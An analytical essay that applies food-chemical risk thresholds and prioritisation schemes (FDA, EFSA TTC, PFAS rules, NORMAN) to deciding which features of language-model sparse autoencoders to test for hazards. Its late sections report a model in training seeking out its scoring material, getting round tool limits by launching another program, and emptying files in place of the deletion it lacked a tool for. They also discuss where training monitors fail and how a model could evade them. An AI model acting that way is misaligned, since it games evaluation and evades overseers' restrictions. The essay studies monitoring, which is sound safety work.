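After the 1958 law, packaging companies began asking the FDA to excuse substances that barely migrated into food. *How FDA's "Threshold of Regulation" Program Works* (Shanklin, Food Safety, 2008) lists the proposed limits. A 1967 proposal set the threshold at 100 parts per billion of the diet, excluding pesticides and heavy metals. An FDA official suggested 50 parts per billion in 1969, and the plastics industry petitioned for the same figure in 1977. The FDA did not adopt a threshold until 1995. Its authority to exempt anything was unclear until the D.C. Circuit ruled on acrylonitrile bottles, and it had no large, consistent collection of toxicity data to work from before the 1980s.

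The industry's petition would have used a detection limit as a safety limit. A substance would have been exempt if a method sensitive to 50 parts per billion found no migration into food, unless there was evidence of a significant risk. In *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995), the FDA explained that it wanted a level at which even an undiscovered carcinogen would pose a negligible risk.

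The agency concentrated on cancer because test animals usually developed it at lower doses than other harm. In two-year feeding studies of 220 compounds, only five had toxic effects other than cancer below 1,000 parts per billion of the diet. All five were pesticides, and none had such effects below 100 parts per billion. A limit low enough for carcinogens would therefore cover the other effects too.

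The FDA compared carcinogens by their TD50, the daily dose that gives cancer to half the test animals after correcting for tumours in untreated ones. More potent carcinogens have lower TD50s. The agency's analysis, which its scientist Alan Rulis published in 1992, covered 477 animal carcinogens. Their potencies formed a bell-shaped curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the dose by the same factor.

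The next step was to convert potency into human risk. A simple way to do this is to assume that risk falls in proportion to dose:

$$\text{lifetime risk} = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{daily dose}}{\text{TD}_{50}}$$

A risk of one in a million then corresponds to a dose 500,000 times smaller than the TD50. For a 60-kilogram adult, a carcinogen with a TD50 of 12.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight would pose that risk at 1.5 micrograms a day. At the same intake, the risk would increase with the carcinogen's potency.

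FDA found that most of the known carcinogens would pose a lifetime risk below one in a million, even on a pessimistic estimate, if they made up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of the diet. That is 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of food. The agency assumed that a person consumes 1,500 grams of solid food and 1,500 grams of liquid a day, so the threshold comes to

$$0.5\ \text{micrograms per kilogram} \times 3\ \text{kilograms} = 1.5\ \text{micrograms a day}$$

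This is about a fortieth of the weight of a grain of table salt.

Some carcinogens would still exceed the target. The FDA accepted this because an untested substance would exceed it only if it were a carcinogen and far more potent than most. If, for illustration, one untested substance in ten causes cancer and three carcinogens in ten are potent enough to exceed the target, then 3% of exempted substances would exceed it. The calculation also depends on the FDA's stated assumption that the 477 carcinogens are representative of all carcinogens, known and unknown.

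Eight comments on the proposal called the limit stricter than necessary, but none supplied data to support a significantly higher one. Another argued for using the average TD50 instead of the most common value. If five carcinogens had TD50s of 1, 10, 10, 10 and 1,000, the most common value would be 10 but the average would be 206, almost entirely because of the weakest carcinogen. The FDA refused because using the average would have let weak carcinogens raise the threshold.

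Known carcinogens could not be exempted, because the Delaney Clause still applied to them, and neither could substances whose structure gave reason to suspect that they caused cancer. An exemption covered only the uses that the FDA had reviewed, since heat or fatty food might draw more of a substance out of the packaging. The FDA could also reopen the case if new evidence appeared.

The FDA also estimated exposure pessimistically. It assumed that people would eat the substance every day for life. If a company reported only how much of the substance the packaging contained, the agency assumed that all of it would reach the food. If a test found none, the FDA considered the test's detection limit when estimating how much might be present. A crude test could therefore make an exemption harder to get, whereas under the "no residue" rule for animal drugs it had made it easier to call meat clean.

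In a pilot study, the FDA usually finished a review under the shortcut in three to four months, compared with one to two years for a full petition about a packaging substance. By 2008, according to Shanklin, the programme had saved the agency an estimated 100 to 150 staff years.

### The threshold of toxicological concern

The FDA's rule gave every untested packaging substance the same limit, whereas the *threshold of toxicological concern* (TTC) varies with chemical structure. The TTC is an intake below which toxicologists presume, from data on tested chemicals, that an untested chemical poses negligible risk. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) sets out its version in *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (2019).

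The structural classes date from 1978, when Cramer and two colleagues devised 33 questions, mostly about a molecule's structure. Class I contains simple molecules that the body processes efficiently, such as common carbohydrates. Class III contains structures that give no reason to presume safety, or that even suggest toxicity, and Class II lies in between. When the researchers tested the scheme on 81 chemicals with known toxicity, the classes overlapped, but animals generally tolerated higher doses of Class I substances.

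Munro and colleagues later collected studies of 613 chemicals. For each chemical, they took the lowest no-observed-adverse-effect level from any study. This level is the highest dose at which a study's researchers saw no harm. Within each class, they found the dose that 95% of the chemicals' levels exceeded, then divided it by 100, the usual safety factor for animal data. In Class III, which had 448 chemicals, that dose was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives 1.5 micrograms per kilogram, or 90 micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram adult.

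| Type of substance | Limit per kilogram of body weight per day | Limit per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| May damage DNA directly | 0.0025 micrograms | 0.15 micrograms |
| Organophosphates and carbamates | 0.3 micrograms | 18 micrograms |
| Class III | 1.5 micrograms | 90 micrograms |
| Class II | 9 micrograms | 540 micrograms |
| Class I | 30 micrograms | 1,800 micrograms |

Organophosphates and carbamates have a separate limit because many are toxic to nerves at low doses. Like the FDA's threshold, the limit for substances that may damage DNA comes from cancer data, but it is ten times lower.

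Suppose a 60-kilogram person who eats a lot of packaged food takes in 60 micrograms of an untested chemical a day, or 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight. If the chemical's structure suggests that it could damage DNA, the intake is 400 times the limit and the chemical needs its own assessment. If the structure raises no such concern and the chemical is not an organophosphate or carbamate, the intake would be below the limit even for a Class III chemical, and the assessor could conclude that harm is unlikely.

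Some of these limits depend on very little data. Class II had only 28 chemicals, so one or two of them determine its fifth percentile. EFSA's scientists recommended in 2012 that assessors treat Class II substances as Class III, but a later workshop with the World Health Organization kept the class for the time being. *Threshold of Toxicological Concern*, an update for substances that cause cancer without damaging DNA directly, had only 18 such substances in Class I, too few to calculate a limit. Its limit for Class III was 2 micrograms per kilogram, close to the existing 1.5.

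EFSA excludes some chemicals from the approach. Metals, proteins, nanomaterials and organosilicon compounds are among those excluded because the database does not represent them. EFSA also excludes steroids, substances that may build up in the body, and the most potent families of carcinogens, including relatives of aflatoxin, because of their potential effects. The list can change with the evidence. EFSA readmitted hydrazines after finding that only two of 57 posed a cancer risk above one in a million at the strictest limit.

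Assessors are also not allowed to use the TTC if adequate toxicity data already exist or European food law requires a company to supply them. A fungicide sprayed on apples would not qualify, but one of its breakdown products might. The approach is also fairly well suited to unidentified hazards found by untargeted testing. *Recent Trends and Challenges on the Non-Targeted Analysis and Risk Assessment* reports that assessors widely use the structural classes for substances that get into food from plastic without being added on purpose, though assessors still need to know a chemical's structure to do this.

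### PFAS and the limits of looking harmless

Manufacturers have made PFAS, the fluorinated chemicals mentioned earlier, since the 1940s. According to EPA's *Lifetime Drinking Water Health Advisories for Four Perfluoroalkyl Substances* (2022), particular concern about their health effects grew only in the early 2000s, after two of the chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, were found in human blood. Both stay in the body for a long time, so a small daily intake can build up.

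A substance with a half-life of one day levels off in the body at about 1.4 times the daily intake. If the half-life is three years, it eventually builds up to nearly 1,600 times the daily intake. A threshold for daily intake can therefore mislead unless it allows for how long the substance stays in the body.

The EPA sharply lowered its estimate of a safe level of PFOA and PFOS in drinking water as evidence came in. In 2016 it advised no more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA or PFOS. In 2022 it issued interim advisories of 0.004 parts per trillion for PFOA, a 17,500-fold reduction, and 0.02 for PFOS. Studies of people had linked the chemicals to several kinds of harm, and the EPA based the new levels on weaker responses to vaccines in children. The advisories were not enforceable.

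Laboratories could not measure such small amounts. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, challenged the advisories in court and complained that the PFOA level was 1,000 times below anything test methods could detect (ACC, 2022). If that is right, any amount of PFOA that a test detected in drinking water exceeded the advisory level, and water in which a test found none could still have exceeded it.

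The enforceable limits had to be measurable. EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation Rulemaking* (2023) proposed a health goal of zero for both PFOA and PFOS but a limit of 4 parts per trillion for each, taking into account what laboratories could measure and treatment plants could remove. EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) made those figures final, limited three other PFAS to 10 parts per trillion each, and set a combined limit for mixtures.

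On 18 May 2026 the EPA proposed keeping its drinking water limits for PFOA and PFOS but letting water systems ask for two more years to comply, until 2031 (EPA, *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule*, 2026). It also proposed repealing the other limits, including the one for mixtures. In January the D.C. Circuit had refused to strike down those other limits without a full hearing, and on 18 September it heard arguments on the whole rule (Environmental and Energy Law Program, *PFAS in Drinking Water*). Neither proposal was final by 21 November (Jones, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, 2026).

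PFAS are the best argument against leaving traces unexamined. Someone who drinks two litres a day of water containing 4 parts per trillion of PFOA takes in 0.008 micrograms a day. The FDA's threshold for packaging substances is almost 190 times that intake. PFOA contains fluorine, so Cramer's questions would put it in Class III, where the limit is more than 11,000 times that intake. An assessor who treated PFOA as an ordinary untested chemical would have set it aside at intakes far above those the EPA now wants to prevent.

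Defenders of the TTC can reply that nobody should treat PFOA as an ordinary substance. EFSA excludes substances that may accumulate in the body because, according to *Prioritization of chemicals in food for risk assessment*, the approach cannot determine a safe level for them. The exclusion does not cover substances merely because they persist in the environment, but PFOA and PFOS also accumulate in the body. This is a good defence of the present rules.

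It is less reassuring about the next such chemical, because assessors can exclude a substance only if they suspect it accumulates. PFOA and PFOS had been in use for decades before their discovery in blood raised concern, and in 2019 EFSA was still calling for better tools to predict accumulation.

The exclusion might also miss some PFAS that leave the body faster. Manufacturers developed GenX chemicals to replace PFOA, and the EPA's 2022 advisory level for them was 10 parts per trillion. Two litres of water at that level contain 0.02 micrograms, 75 times less than the FDA's threshold. Advisory levels include safety margins, so exceeding one does not mean people will become ill. But a regulator who wants those margins cannot rely on either general threshold to provide them.

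### Whether the premises hold for features

A threshold for a language model would let assessors skip any feature whose activity in ordinary use stayed below some level. Similar thresholds for chemicals depend on a representative set of tested substances, a common measure of potency, a measure of exposure, and a way to exclude the most potent kinds from the threshold. We have at best a partial equivalent of each for features.

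Most of the features that researchers have steered already looked suspicious, so they are not representative. Vetter and colleagues drew even their random comparison features from a shortlist of features that had become more active during harmful fine-tuning. A threshold based on such features might be too strict for ordinary ones and still miss kinds of hazard that nobody thought to look for.

An EFSA panel faced a similar gap in *Methodological principles and scientific methods to be taken into account*. It decided that the TTC was unsuitable in general for banned veterinary drugs, partly because the database contained few substances with drug-like effects. By the same reasoning, a threshold based on features from chat models might not apply to a model trained to run for days as a programming agent.

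Potency is harder to define for features than for carcinogens. Research groups measure steering strength in different units, and some features reverse their effect as strength increases, so linear extrapolation from a strong effect down to a one-in-a-million risk is unsafe. Many features would have no equivalent of a TD50, because the model's output would become incoherent before half its answers were harmful.

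The FDA could also rely on cancer appearing at lower doses than other harms. Language models have no known equivalent. A feature might affect cheating at a strength that has no effect on deception, so a threshold would need to be set separately for several behaviours or based on the most sensitive one.

Exposure looks easier to measure, since a developer can record how often and how strongly each feature is active, but an average could hide what matters most. Suppose one feature is active at 1% of its maximum on every token, and another at full strength on one token in ten million. The second has an average activation 100,000 times lower, but it might be the one that starts an act of sabotage. Food regulators have the same problem with fast-acting poisons, and EFSA advises considering intake over 24 hours or less if a substance's structure suggests it is acutely toxic. The equivalent for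 features would be to record the highest activation as well as the average.

Developers could borrow the FDA's approach to negative results. If a feature was never active in a sample of ten million tokens, its true rate could still be about three in ten million. A model that writes 100 million responses a day, of 500 tokens each, produces 50 billion tokens, so at that rate the feature would be active about 15,000 times a day. An assessor should therefore not record its exposure as zero. Exposure also depends on use, since a feature that is inactive in conversation may be active when the model has access to a company's servers. An exemption should specify the uses it covers, as the FDA's exemptions do.

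Chemists set aside the most potent kinds of chemical by looking for structures that have caused harm before. The nearest equivalent for a feature is its label, perhaps combined with the words it promotes and its similarity to known hazards. Alarming labels help identify hazardous features, but the persona features in GPT-4o showed that some hazardous features have harmless-sounding labels.

In 1995 the FDA let a worrying chemical structure disqualify a substance, but it did not trust a harmless-looking structure enough to allow a higher limit. Feature labels should be used the same way. A worrying label should be enough to get a feature examined, but a harmless-looking one should not raise the threshold below which features are skipped.

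The FDA also refused to exempt whole families of chemicals based on reviews of only one or two members. It cited 75 dioxins whose toxicity varies widely with the number and position of their chlorine atoms. The same caution applies to clearing a family of similar features after testing one.

The legal reasoning behind the FDA's threshold also applies poorly to features. To qualify, a packaging substance had to have no technical effect in the food. The agency would not exempt ingredients that companies add on purpose, because those are meant to have an effect. Most features are more like ingredients, because they help produce the model's output. Low activity is therefore a weaker reason to ignore a feature than low migration into food is to ignore a packaging substance.

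### A threshold from a random sample

A developer could still try to build such a threshold from data. It would draw features at random from the whole dictionary, whatever their labels, and run the hazard test described earlier on each one. For each feature, it would record the onset, which is the lowest strength at which harm rose clearly above the controls. If the output became incoherent first, the developer would record only that no harm had appeared up to that point.

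The lowest onset in the sample gives a starting point for the threshold. The remaining question is how many untested features could have a lower one. To be 95% confident that no more than a share $q$ of the dictionary does, the developer needs a sample of size

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

The table applies this to the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, with its 11.7 million live features, and assumes 2,100 continuations per feature.

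| Share that may have a lower onset | Features to test | Continuations | Features that could have a lower onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 124,000 | 585,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 628,000 | 117,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6.3 million | 11,700 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | 630 million | 117 |

Any large developer could do the work in the first rows. The fifth percentile is good enough for the TTC, but here it would leave more than half a million features whose onset might be lower. Most of them might be only slightly more potent, and a safety margin would cover those. If the lowest onset in the sample were 0.4 times the average size of the model's internal activity, a tenfold margin would put the threshold at 0.04 times that average. Assessors would skip features that never exceeded that level in use.

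A margin helps only if potency tails off gradually, as it does for the FDA's carcinogens. It would do little against a small group of extremely potent features. If such features make up one in 10,000 of the dictionary, a sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including at least one. Toxicologists know to exclude relatives of aflatoxin from the threshold because someone has already studied aflatoxin.

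It is also unclear how many features the threshold would exempt. Researchers have produced some harmful effects by steering features far beyond their natural range, which suggests that some features may stay well below the level where harm begins in normal use. But because JumpReLU SAEs set small activations to zero, many of their features may be either inactive or already above a cautious threshold.

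The steering studies discussed so far do not settle this. They do not report the spread of onsets in a random sample of a whole dictionary, how onsets compare with the highest activations in everyday use, what share of hazardous features have harmless labels, or whether an onset measured in one model helps predict the onset in the next. The random sample would also answer the question about labels if it contained enough hazardous features. If one feature in 1,000 is hazardous, finding 477 of them, as many as the FDA had carcinogens, would mean steering about 477,000 features.

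### Small amounts that add up

A substance can be below its own limit and still contribute to harm. Chemists have identified hundreds of PFAS in water, soil and air, and people often drink several at once. The mixture limit in the 2024 rule uses a *hazard index*, which divides the concentration $C$ of each chemical by its health-based level $H$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{hazard index} = \frac{C_1}{H_1} + \frac{C_2}{H_2} + \dots$$

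Water with 6 parts per trillion each of PFNA and PFHxS, two PFAS with health-based levels of 10, would meet both individual limits but exceed the combined limit of 1, because its index would be 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6). EPA based the combined limit on decades of research showing that chemicals can have additive effects even when each is present at a low level. EFSA also assumes by default that doses add up. If assessors do not know exactly what a mixture contains, EFSA allows them to apply the strictest relevant limit to the total, provided they can rule out the excluded groups.

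Features always occur in mixtures, with up to 300 active on an average token. If 300 features were each at 1% of their threshold, the index, which is the sum of these fractions, would be 3. Adding all the fractions may be wrong for features, though, because some, such as OpenAI's helpful-assistant features, counteract others. It would be more sensible to add only the fractions for features that push towards the same harm, but researchers would first have to know which ones do.

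A feature's effects can also build up over time, even though its activation does not carry over from one conversation to the next. Suppose a feature causes a model to leave a security flaw in, on average, one more of every 100,000 code files it writes. A test of ordinary size would not detect the increase, but a model that writes ten million files a day would produce 100 extra flawed files daily, and each would remain in use until someone found the flaw. Effects could build up in the same way in notes that an agent saves for later or text that developers use to train the next model. An assessment of exposure would need to count these lasting outputs as well as what happens in a single conversation.

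Larger dictionaries create another loophole. When one San Francisco feature splits into eleven finer ones, each is active on only part of the text that activated the original. If the threshold depended on how often a feature is active, all eleven might fall below it even though the original was above it and the model had not changed. A larger dictionary makes a rule that acts on any detection stricter, but it would make this rule more lenient. To prevent this, assessors would have to add up the activity of related features and compare the total with the threshold.

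## Choosing what to assess first

A developer that can't test every feature, and has no threshold for safely skipping most of them, has to decide which to test first. Chemical regulators often make this kind of decision, because food and water contain far more substances than anyone has studied. Their ranking schemes differ most in how they treat a substance about which almost nothing is known. A scheme can give it a low score because there is no evidence against it, or put it on a separate list for further research.

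### Scoring chemicals on the evidence against them

In June 2025 the FDA published a draft method for deciding which chemicals already in the food supply to reassess first. Under the FDA's *Tool for the Prioritization of Food Chemicals for Post-Market Assessment* (2025), agency specialists score each chemical from 1 to 9 on four public health criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a 9 | What earns a 1 | Score if the answer is unknown |
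|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Severe effects, such as cancer | Low toxicity | Depends on the type of data |
| Change in exposure | A considerable increase | No increase | 3 |
| Susceptible groups | Present in food meant for infants, for example | Not present in such food | 5 |
| New scientific information | Likely to change earlier conclusions greatly | No new information | 3 if its impact is uncertain |

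The toxicity score is the worst result from seven types of data, including cancer, nerve damage and build-up in the body. A chemical that scores 9 for cancer and 1 for everything else gets a 9.

The draft had three more criteria: how much attention a chemical was getting, what other governments had done about it, and whether ignoring it would damage public confidence. The agency averaged each group of criteria and then averaged the two results. Its example, "Chemical Y", scored 9, 3, 9 and 3 on public health and 9, 5 and 5 on the rest:

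$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{9+3+9+3}{4} + \frac{9+5+5}{3}\right) \approx 6.2$$

Half the final score therefore depended on public and political reaction. A chemical that averaged 7 on public health and 1 on the rest would have scored 4. One that averaged 3 on public health and 9 on the rest would have scored 6 and ranked above it.

Five outside experts reviewed the draft. In Versar's *External Letter Peer Review of FDA's Post-market Assessment Prioritization Tool* (2025), one of them questions combining such different kinds of information and suggests rating public health with a number and public interest with a letter, so that a "9a" would be high on both. The FDA removed outside concern from the ranking in the version it adopted in May 2026, according to *FDA Expands Post-Market Review of Food Chemical Safety*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

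The draft tended to keep neglected chemicals low on the list. A chemical the FDA had never assessed scored 3 for change in exposure, and if nobody had published anything new about it, it scored 1 for new information. One reviewer raised the possibility of a higher score for chemicals the agency had never assessed (FDA, 2026). The reviewers' comments also included the objection that current exposure would be a better guide to risk than change in exposure, since people may have been eating too much of a chemical for decades. The agency kept all four criteria but revised their definitions.

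Adding scores also misrepresents how hazard and exposure combine to create risk. A chemical that scores 9 for toxicity and 1 for exposure gets the same total as one that scores 5 for each, whereas multiplying the scores would give 9 and 25. One reviewer suggested a single risk criterion that combines toxicity and exposure. Attribution already combines a feature's leverage and activation in this way.

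Some cases can be assessed without being ranked first. According to Covington's *FDA Takes Key Steps to Advance Post-Market Safety Assessments of Food Chemicals* (2026), the FDA first takes out chemicals that need immediate assessment, such as those with evidence that they may cause cancer. A developer could do the same with a feature if researchers have already found that it produces harmful behaviour, without first calculating its score.

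### Sorting chemicals by what is missing

The NORMAN network, a European group that has pooled data on environmental pollutants since 2005, first asks what information is missing. It puts each substance into one of six categories according to the action needed, then ranks substances within each category. It does this because, in its view, ordinary rankings tend to discard poorly studied substances or set them aside for lack of data that nobody has been asked to collect.

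The scheme uses a series of questions with fixed cut-offs. For European waters, a substance counts as sufficiently monitored if there are recent measurements from at least four countries and 100 sites. The scheme then compares its concentrations with the level below which scientists expect no harm to wildlife. It also checks whether laboratories can measure concentrations that low, which they often could not do for the hormone 17β-estradiol in wastewater.

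The same categories would work for features:

| Category | What is known about a substance | Next step for the substance | Next step for a comparable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It often exceeds a well-tested safe level | Control emissions | Change the model or monitor the feature |
| 2 | The hazard is known, but monitoring is thin | Measure it in more places | Record its activation in ordinary use |
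| 3 | It is common, but its safe level is only a prediction | Test its toxicity | Steer it |
| 4 | Laboratories cannot measure low enough | Improve the method | Train a larger or more specialised SAE |
| 5 | Both monitoring and hazard data are poor | Screen for it and test it | Record its activation, then steer it |
| 6 | Good data show little risk | Monitor less, but check mixtures | Retest it in new versions and in groups |

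Nearly all of the 11.7 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would go into category 5, but one of the two missing pieces of information is much easier to collect than the other. Running an SAE on ordinary conversations records the activation of every feature at once, whereas researchers have to steer features one at a time or in small groups. A developer could therefore measure exposure for the whole dictionary first and use the results to decide which features to steer.

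NORMAN has tried its scheme on a backlog similar in kind, if not in size. Its members searched instrument readings from 84 samples of treated wastewater, collected in 12 countries, for 65,690 substances. For 96% of these, the network had no measurements from targeted tests. Only 20 substances fell into the category that calls for immediate action once laboratories confirm them. Another 485 also often seemed to exceed their safe levels, but those levels were computer predictions, so the next step was to test the substances' toxicity.

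When the network combined these results with its older measurements, it had 677 high-priority substances and 7,455 medium-priority ones. More than 37,000 others were medium priority but of uncertain identity, and it could not reach a conclusion about another 19,000 or so. About 85% of the list therefore remained uncertain. But the exercise split the backlog into several smaller ones, each with an obvious next step.

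### Finding features to test

Interpretability teams have no comparable scoring system. They use several search methods, and each one tends to find a different kind of feature.

Researchers using targeted prompts give the model a text about their subject and list the most active features. Many of these will track grammar, punctuation or incidental words. An email from a fraudster, for example, may activate features for greetings and bank names. Templeton and colleagues got better results by using several prompts about the same subject. They kept the features that were active on all of them and discarded those that were also active on contrasting prompts without that subject.

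Another method is to start from a feature already known to matter and examine the features whose directions are most similar to it. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and *Vertigo*, Hitchcock's film set in San Francisco. Once one feature has proved hazardous, checking its nearest neighbours is a good way to find related ones. However, these neighbours share a subject, and the search can miss a feature that causes the same harm by another route, because that feature may point in a quite different direction.

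Attribution starts from a harmful output and can find features that nobody would have searched for by name. But it needs an example of the harm, so it can't find a feature whose harmful effect has not yet appeared.

Instead of searching a general dictionary, researchers can also train an SAE mainly on text from the domain that worries them. A concept that appears once in a million tokens of ordinary text may appear once in a thousand tokens of a specialised collection, which makes the SAE much more likely to learn a separate feature for it. The resulting dictionary will be poor at describing text outside that domain.

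### Safety features in a small Qwen model

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combined contrasting prompts with specialised SAEs. They trained SAEs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on questions and answers about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. They then collected 10,000 pairs of texts. One text in each pair contained a concept from these domains, and a language model rewrote it to produce the other, removing the concept and changing as little else as possible.

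They kept a feature only if it passed two tests. Its *precision*, the share of its activations that fell on texts with the concept, had to exceed 0.75. Its *recall*, the share of texts with the concept that activated it, had to exceed 0.2. The invented features below show how the two tests work on 100 pairs.

| Feature | Texts with the concept on which it is active | Rewrites on which it is active | Precision | Recall | Kept? |
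|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.30 | Yes |
| B | 90 | 80 | 0.53 | 0.90 | No |
| C | 15 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 | No |

Feature B probably tracks something both texts share, such as the format of a news report. Feature C activates only on texts in the category, but on too few of them. Weng and colleagues set the recall requirement low because a single feature usually represents a narrow part of a broad concept, and they used more than 70 categories. A feature for one unusual kind of attack could still fail if its category includes many other kinds.

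The method also depends on the quality of the rewrites. In one published pair, the original text reports that a man stabbed two people and took a hostage. The rewrite changes the stabbing to a "physical altercation" but keeps the hostage-taking. A feature for hostage-taking would be active on both texts, which would count against it in the filter.

The search produced 1,758 safety-related features with written explanations, 309 of them about pornography. The way the researchers set up the SAE strongly affected how many there were to find. The table compares five SAEs trained on the same part of layer 17, each with 20,480 features.

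| Features allowed to be active at once | Reconstruction error | Safety-related features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE that reconstructed the model's activity most accurately had no usable safety features. Weng and colleagues think this is because safety subjects are only a small part of what the model represents, and a less sparse SAE has fewer features for them. A team that chose its SAE by reconstruction error alone would have picked the worst one for finding safety features and might have concluded that the model had none.

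The selection is mostly based on correlation. Weng and colleagues steered a few of the features and found that the model's behaviour changed in the expected direction, but they say this is not a systematic test. They also asked the model about 20 pornographic websites, and three features closely tracked its answers on most of them. Those features were barely active for OnlyFans, which the model still confidently classed as an adult site, so a monitor that relied on them would have missed it.

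### Comparing a model before and after training

To find the persona features in GPT-4o, OpenAI ranked features by how much their activation rose during training, a method that doesn't require a list of concepts. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues had much less success with this method in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They trained small models to have harmless quirks, so that they knew what a search ought to find. One quirk was a preference for Italian dishes whenever food came up, and another was mentioning submarines in any discussion of the military.

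For the SAE test, they used twelve versions of Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, each trained to have one of these two quirks. They ran 50 prompts on unrelated general subjects through each version and through the original model. From a dictionary of 16,384 features, they took the 150 whose activation had risen most and had a language model judge from the labels whether each was relevant to the quirk.

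The judge found at most about 7% of the listed features relevant. To find out how many would look relevant by chance, Szablewski and colleagues also had the judge look for submarines in the Italian food models and for Italian food in the submarine models. They used those results to set a noise floor and treated only scores above it as real. Only one of the twelve models exceeded it, with 6.2% of features relevant against a floor of 5.7%, a difference of about one feature on a list of 150. The best score for an Italian food model was 7.0%, below a floor of 7.5%.

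The search worked better when the researchers already knew which subject to test. On 20 prompts about military subjects that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine models exceeded the noise floor. The Italian food models still mostly failed on prompts about food. A developer looking for an unknown fault doesn't know the subject in advance, so the result with general prompts is more relevant.

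The study suggests that a list of the most changed features can consist almost entirely of irrelevant ones, even when something has definitely changed. It doesn't show that the comparison is useless for large models, because the dictionary was small, the quirks were mild, and the judge read labels without testing what the features did. OpenAI steered its candidates, which is how it found hazards with harmless labels. Szablewski and colleagues also cite an earlier success, in which teams used SAEs, among other methods, to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model.

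The comparison has the same weakness as the FDA's exposure criterion. It ranks features by change, so a hazardous feature that was already active before the training stage in question will not stand out. Anthropic found that some of Claude Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour increased during post-training, but much of it was already present after the first stage of training. For that stage, the only earlier version to compare with is a model that has learned very little.

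### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

Anthropic used a concept list on a much larger scale while training Claude Mythos Preview. In a six-step procedure, it monitored a chosen set of features to find worrying episodes. The features came from an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

1. The researchers wrote a list of concepts, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress.
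2. An automated system built pairs of contrasting texts for each concept and used them to identify matching features. The team added other features that it had noticed while studying individual transcripts.
3. At intervals during post-training, the team sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile compared with a calibration set, a collection of transcripts that served as a baseline.
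4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters of similar cases.
5. The team removed clusters in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character.
6. It filtered the remaining clusters for notable or worrying behaviour, and people read the worst ones.

Anthropic describes three of the many episodes this turned up. In the first, the model searched the file system for material on how its task would be scored, and found it. In the second, it got around the limits of its tools by opening another program to run commands. In the third, it was supposed to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered emptying them. The solution was valid, but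 Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction, when it internally represented doing so as wrong, might encourage worse behaviour elsewhere.

The team sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but it never used the activations directly as a training signal. This was sensible because a model trained to keep certain features inactive might learn to behave the same way without activating them.

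The 99th-percentile threshold serves more to limit how many transcripts people read than to warn of bad behavior. If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of them, however well or badly the model behaves. With 50 watched features that were active independently, about 40% of transcripts would have at least one flag. Related features are often active together, so the real share would be lower, but most of the selection of what people read still happens in the later steps.

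Scoring each transcript by its highest activation helps to catch brief acts, but it also favours long transcripts. If 1% of transcripts with 1,000 tokens exceed the threshold by chance, nearly 10% of those with 10,000 tokens will, assuming each token has the same chance. Comparing transcripts of similar length would avoid this bias.

The calibration set should consist of transcripts that someone has checked. If 2% of its transcripts contain the behaviour the team is looking for, and those have the highest activations, the threshold will fall in the middle of them, and about half of similar cases in the future will go unflagged.

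Removing a whole cluster is efficient, but it can remove a real case along with hundreds of stories. A reviewer could guard against this by reading a few random transcripts from every discarded cluster. The three examples are good evidence that the pipeline can find real problems, but Anthropic's account doesn't report how many transcripts each step removed or how many bad episodes the pipeline missed.

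### Every feature or one question at a time

Some researchers want to find and understand every feature in a model. Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan that could reveal a wide range of problems, including ones nobody anticipated. A complete inventory would also be the only firm basis for saying that a model lacks a dangerous feature, since a team that has looked only for deception can't rule out unrelated hazards.

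Complete records can also help people answer questions they think of later. NORMAN's members keep digital copies of everything their instruments picked up in a sample, and when a new substance causes concern, they search the old recordings for it. A developer could store feature activations from a sample of transcripts for the same purpose. If researchers found next year that a feature about polite hesitation was hazardous, they could check how often it had been active this year without running the conversations again.

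The main reason to start from a concrete safety question is that researchers can tell whether they have answered it. Weng and colleagues studied how their Qwen model handled a request involving the sexual exploitation of a child. In English, features for individual words were active first, then features for exploitation, and the model refused. In Hindi, the exploitation features were weak or absent, and the model did not refuse. That result points to a specific fault that a developer can repair before running the test again.

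A large inventory of features can also miss the ones that matter most, as the SAEs for layer 17 show, and nobody can yet use one to prove that a hazard is absent. Concrete questions are a better starting point for deciding what to test this month.

A list of questions is limited to what people think to ask. One headed by deception, reward hacking and violence reflects what the researchers already fear. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their four domains leave out deceptive alignment (in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals), privacy leaks and self-replication. None of the concepts on Anthropic's published list would lead someone directly to the "understatement" feature in GPT-4o.

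Chemical priority lists have the same limitation. The Food Packaging Forum asked the FDA to add hazards such as endocrine disruption (interference with the body's hormones) and to assess related chemicals together, but the agency adopted neither suggestion, according to the group's *U.S. FDA finalizes systematic process for the post-market assessment of food chemicals*. A chemical that mainly affects hormones could therefore rank lower than it would on a list that scored this hazard separately.

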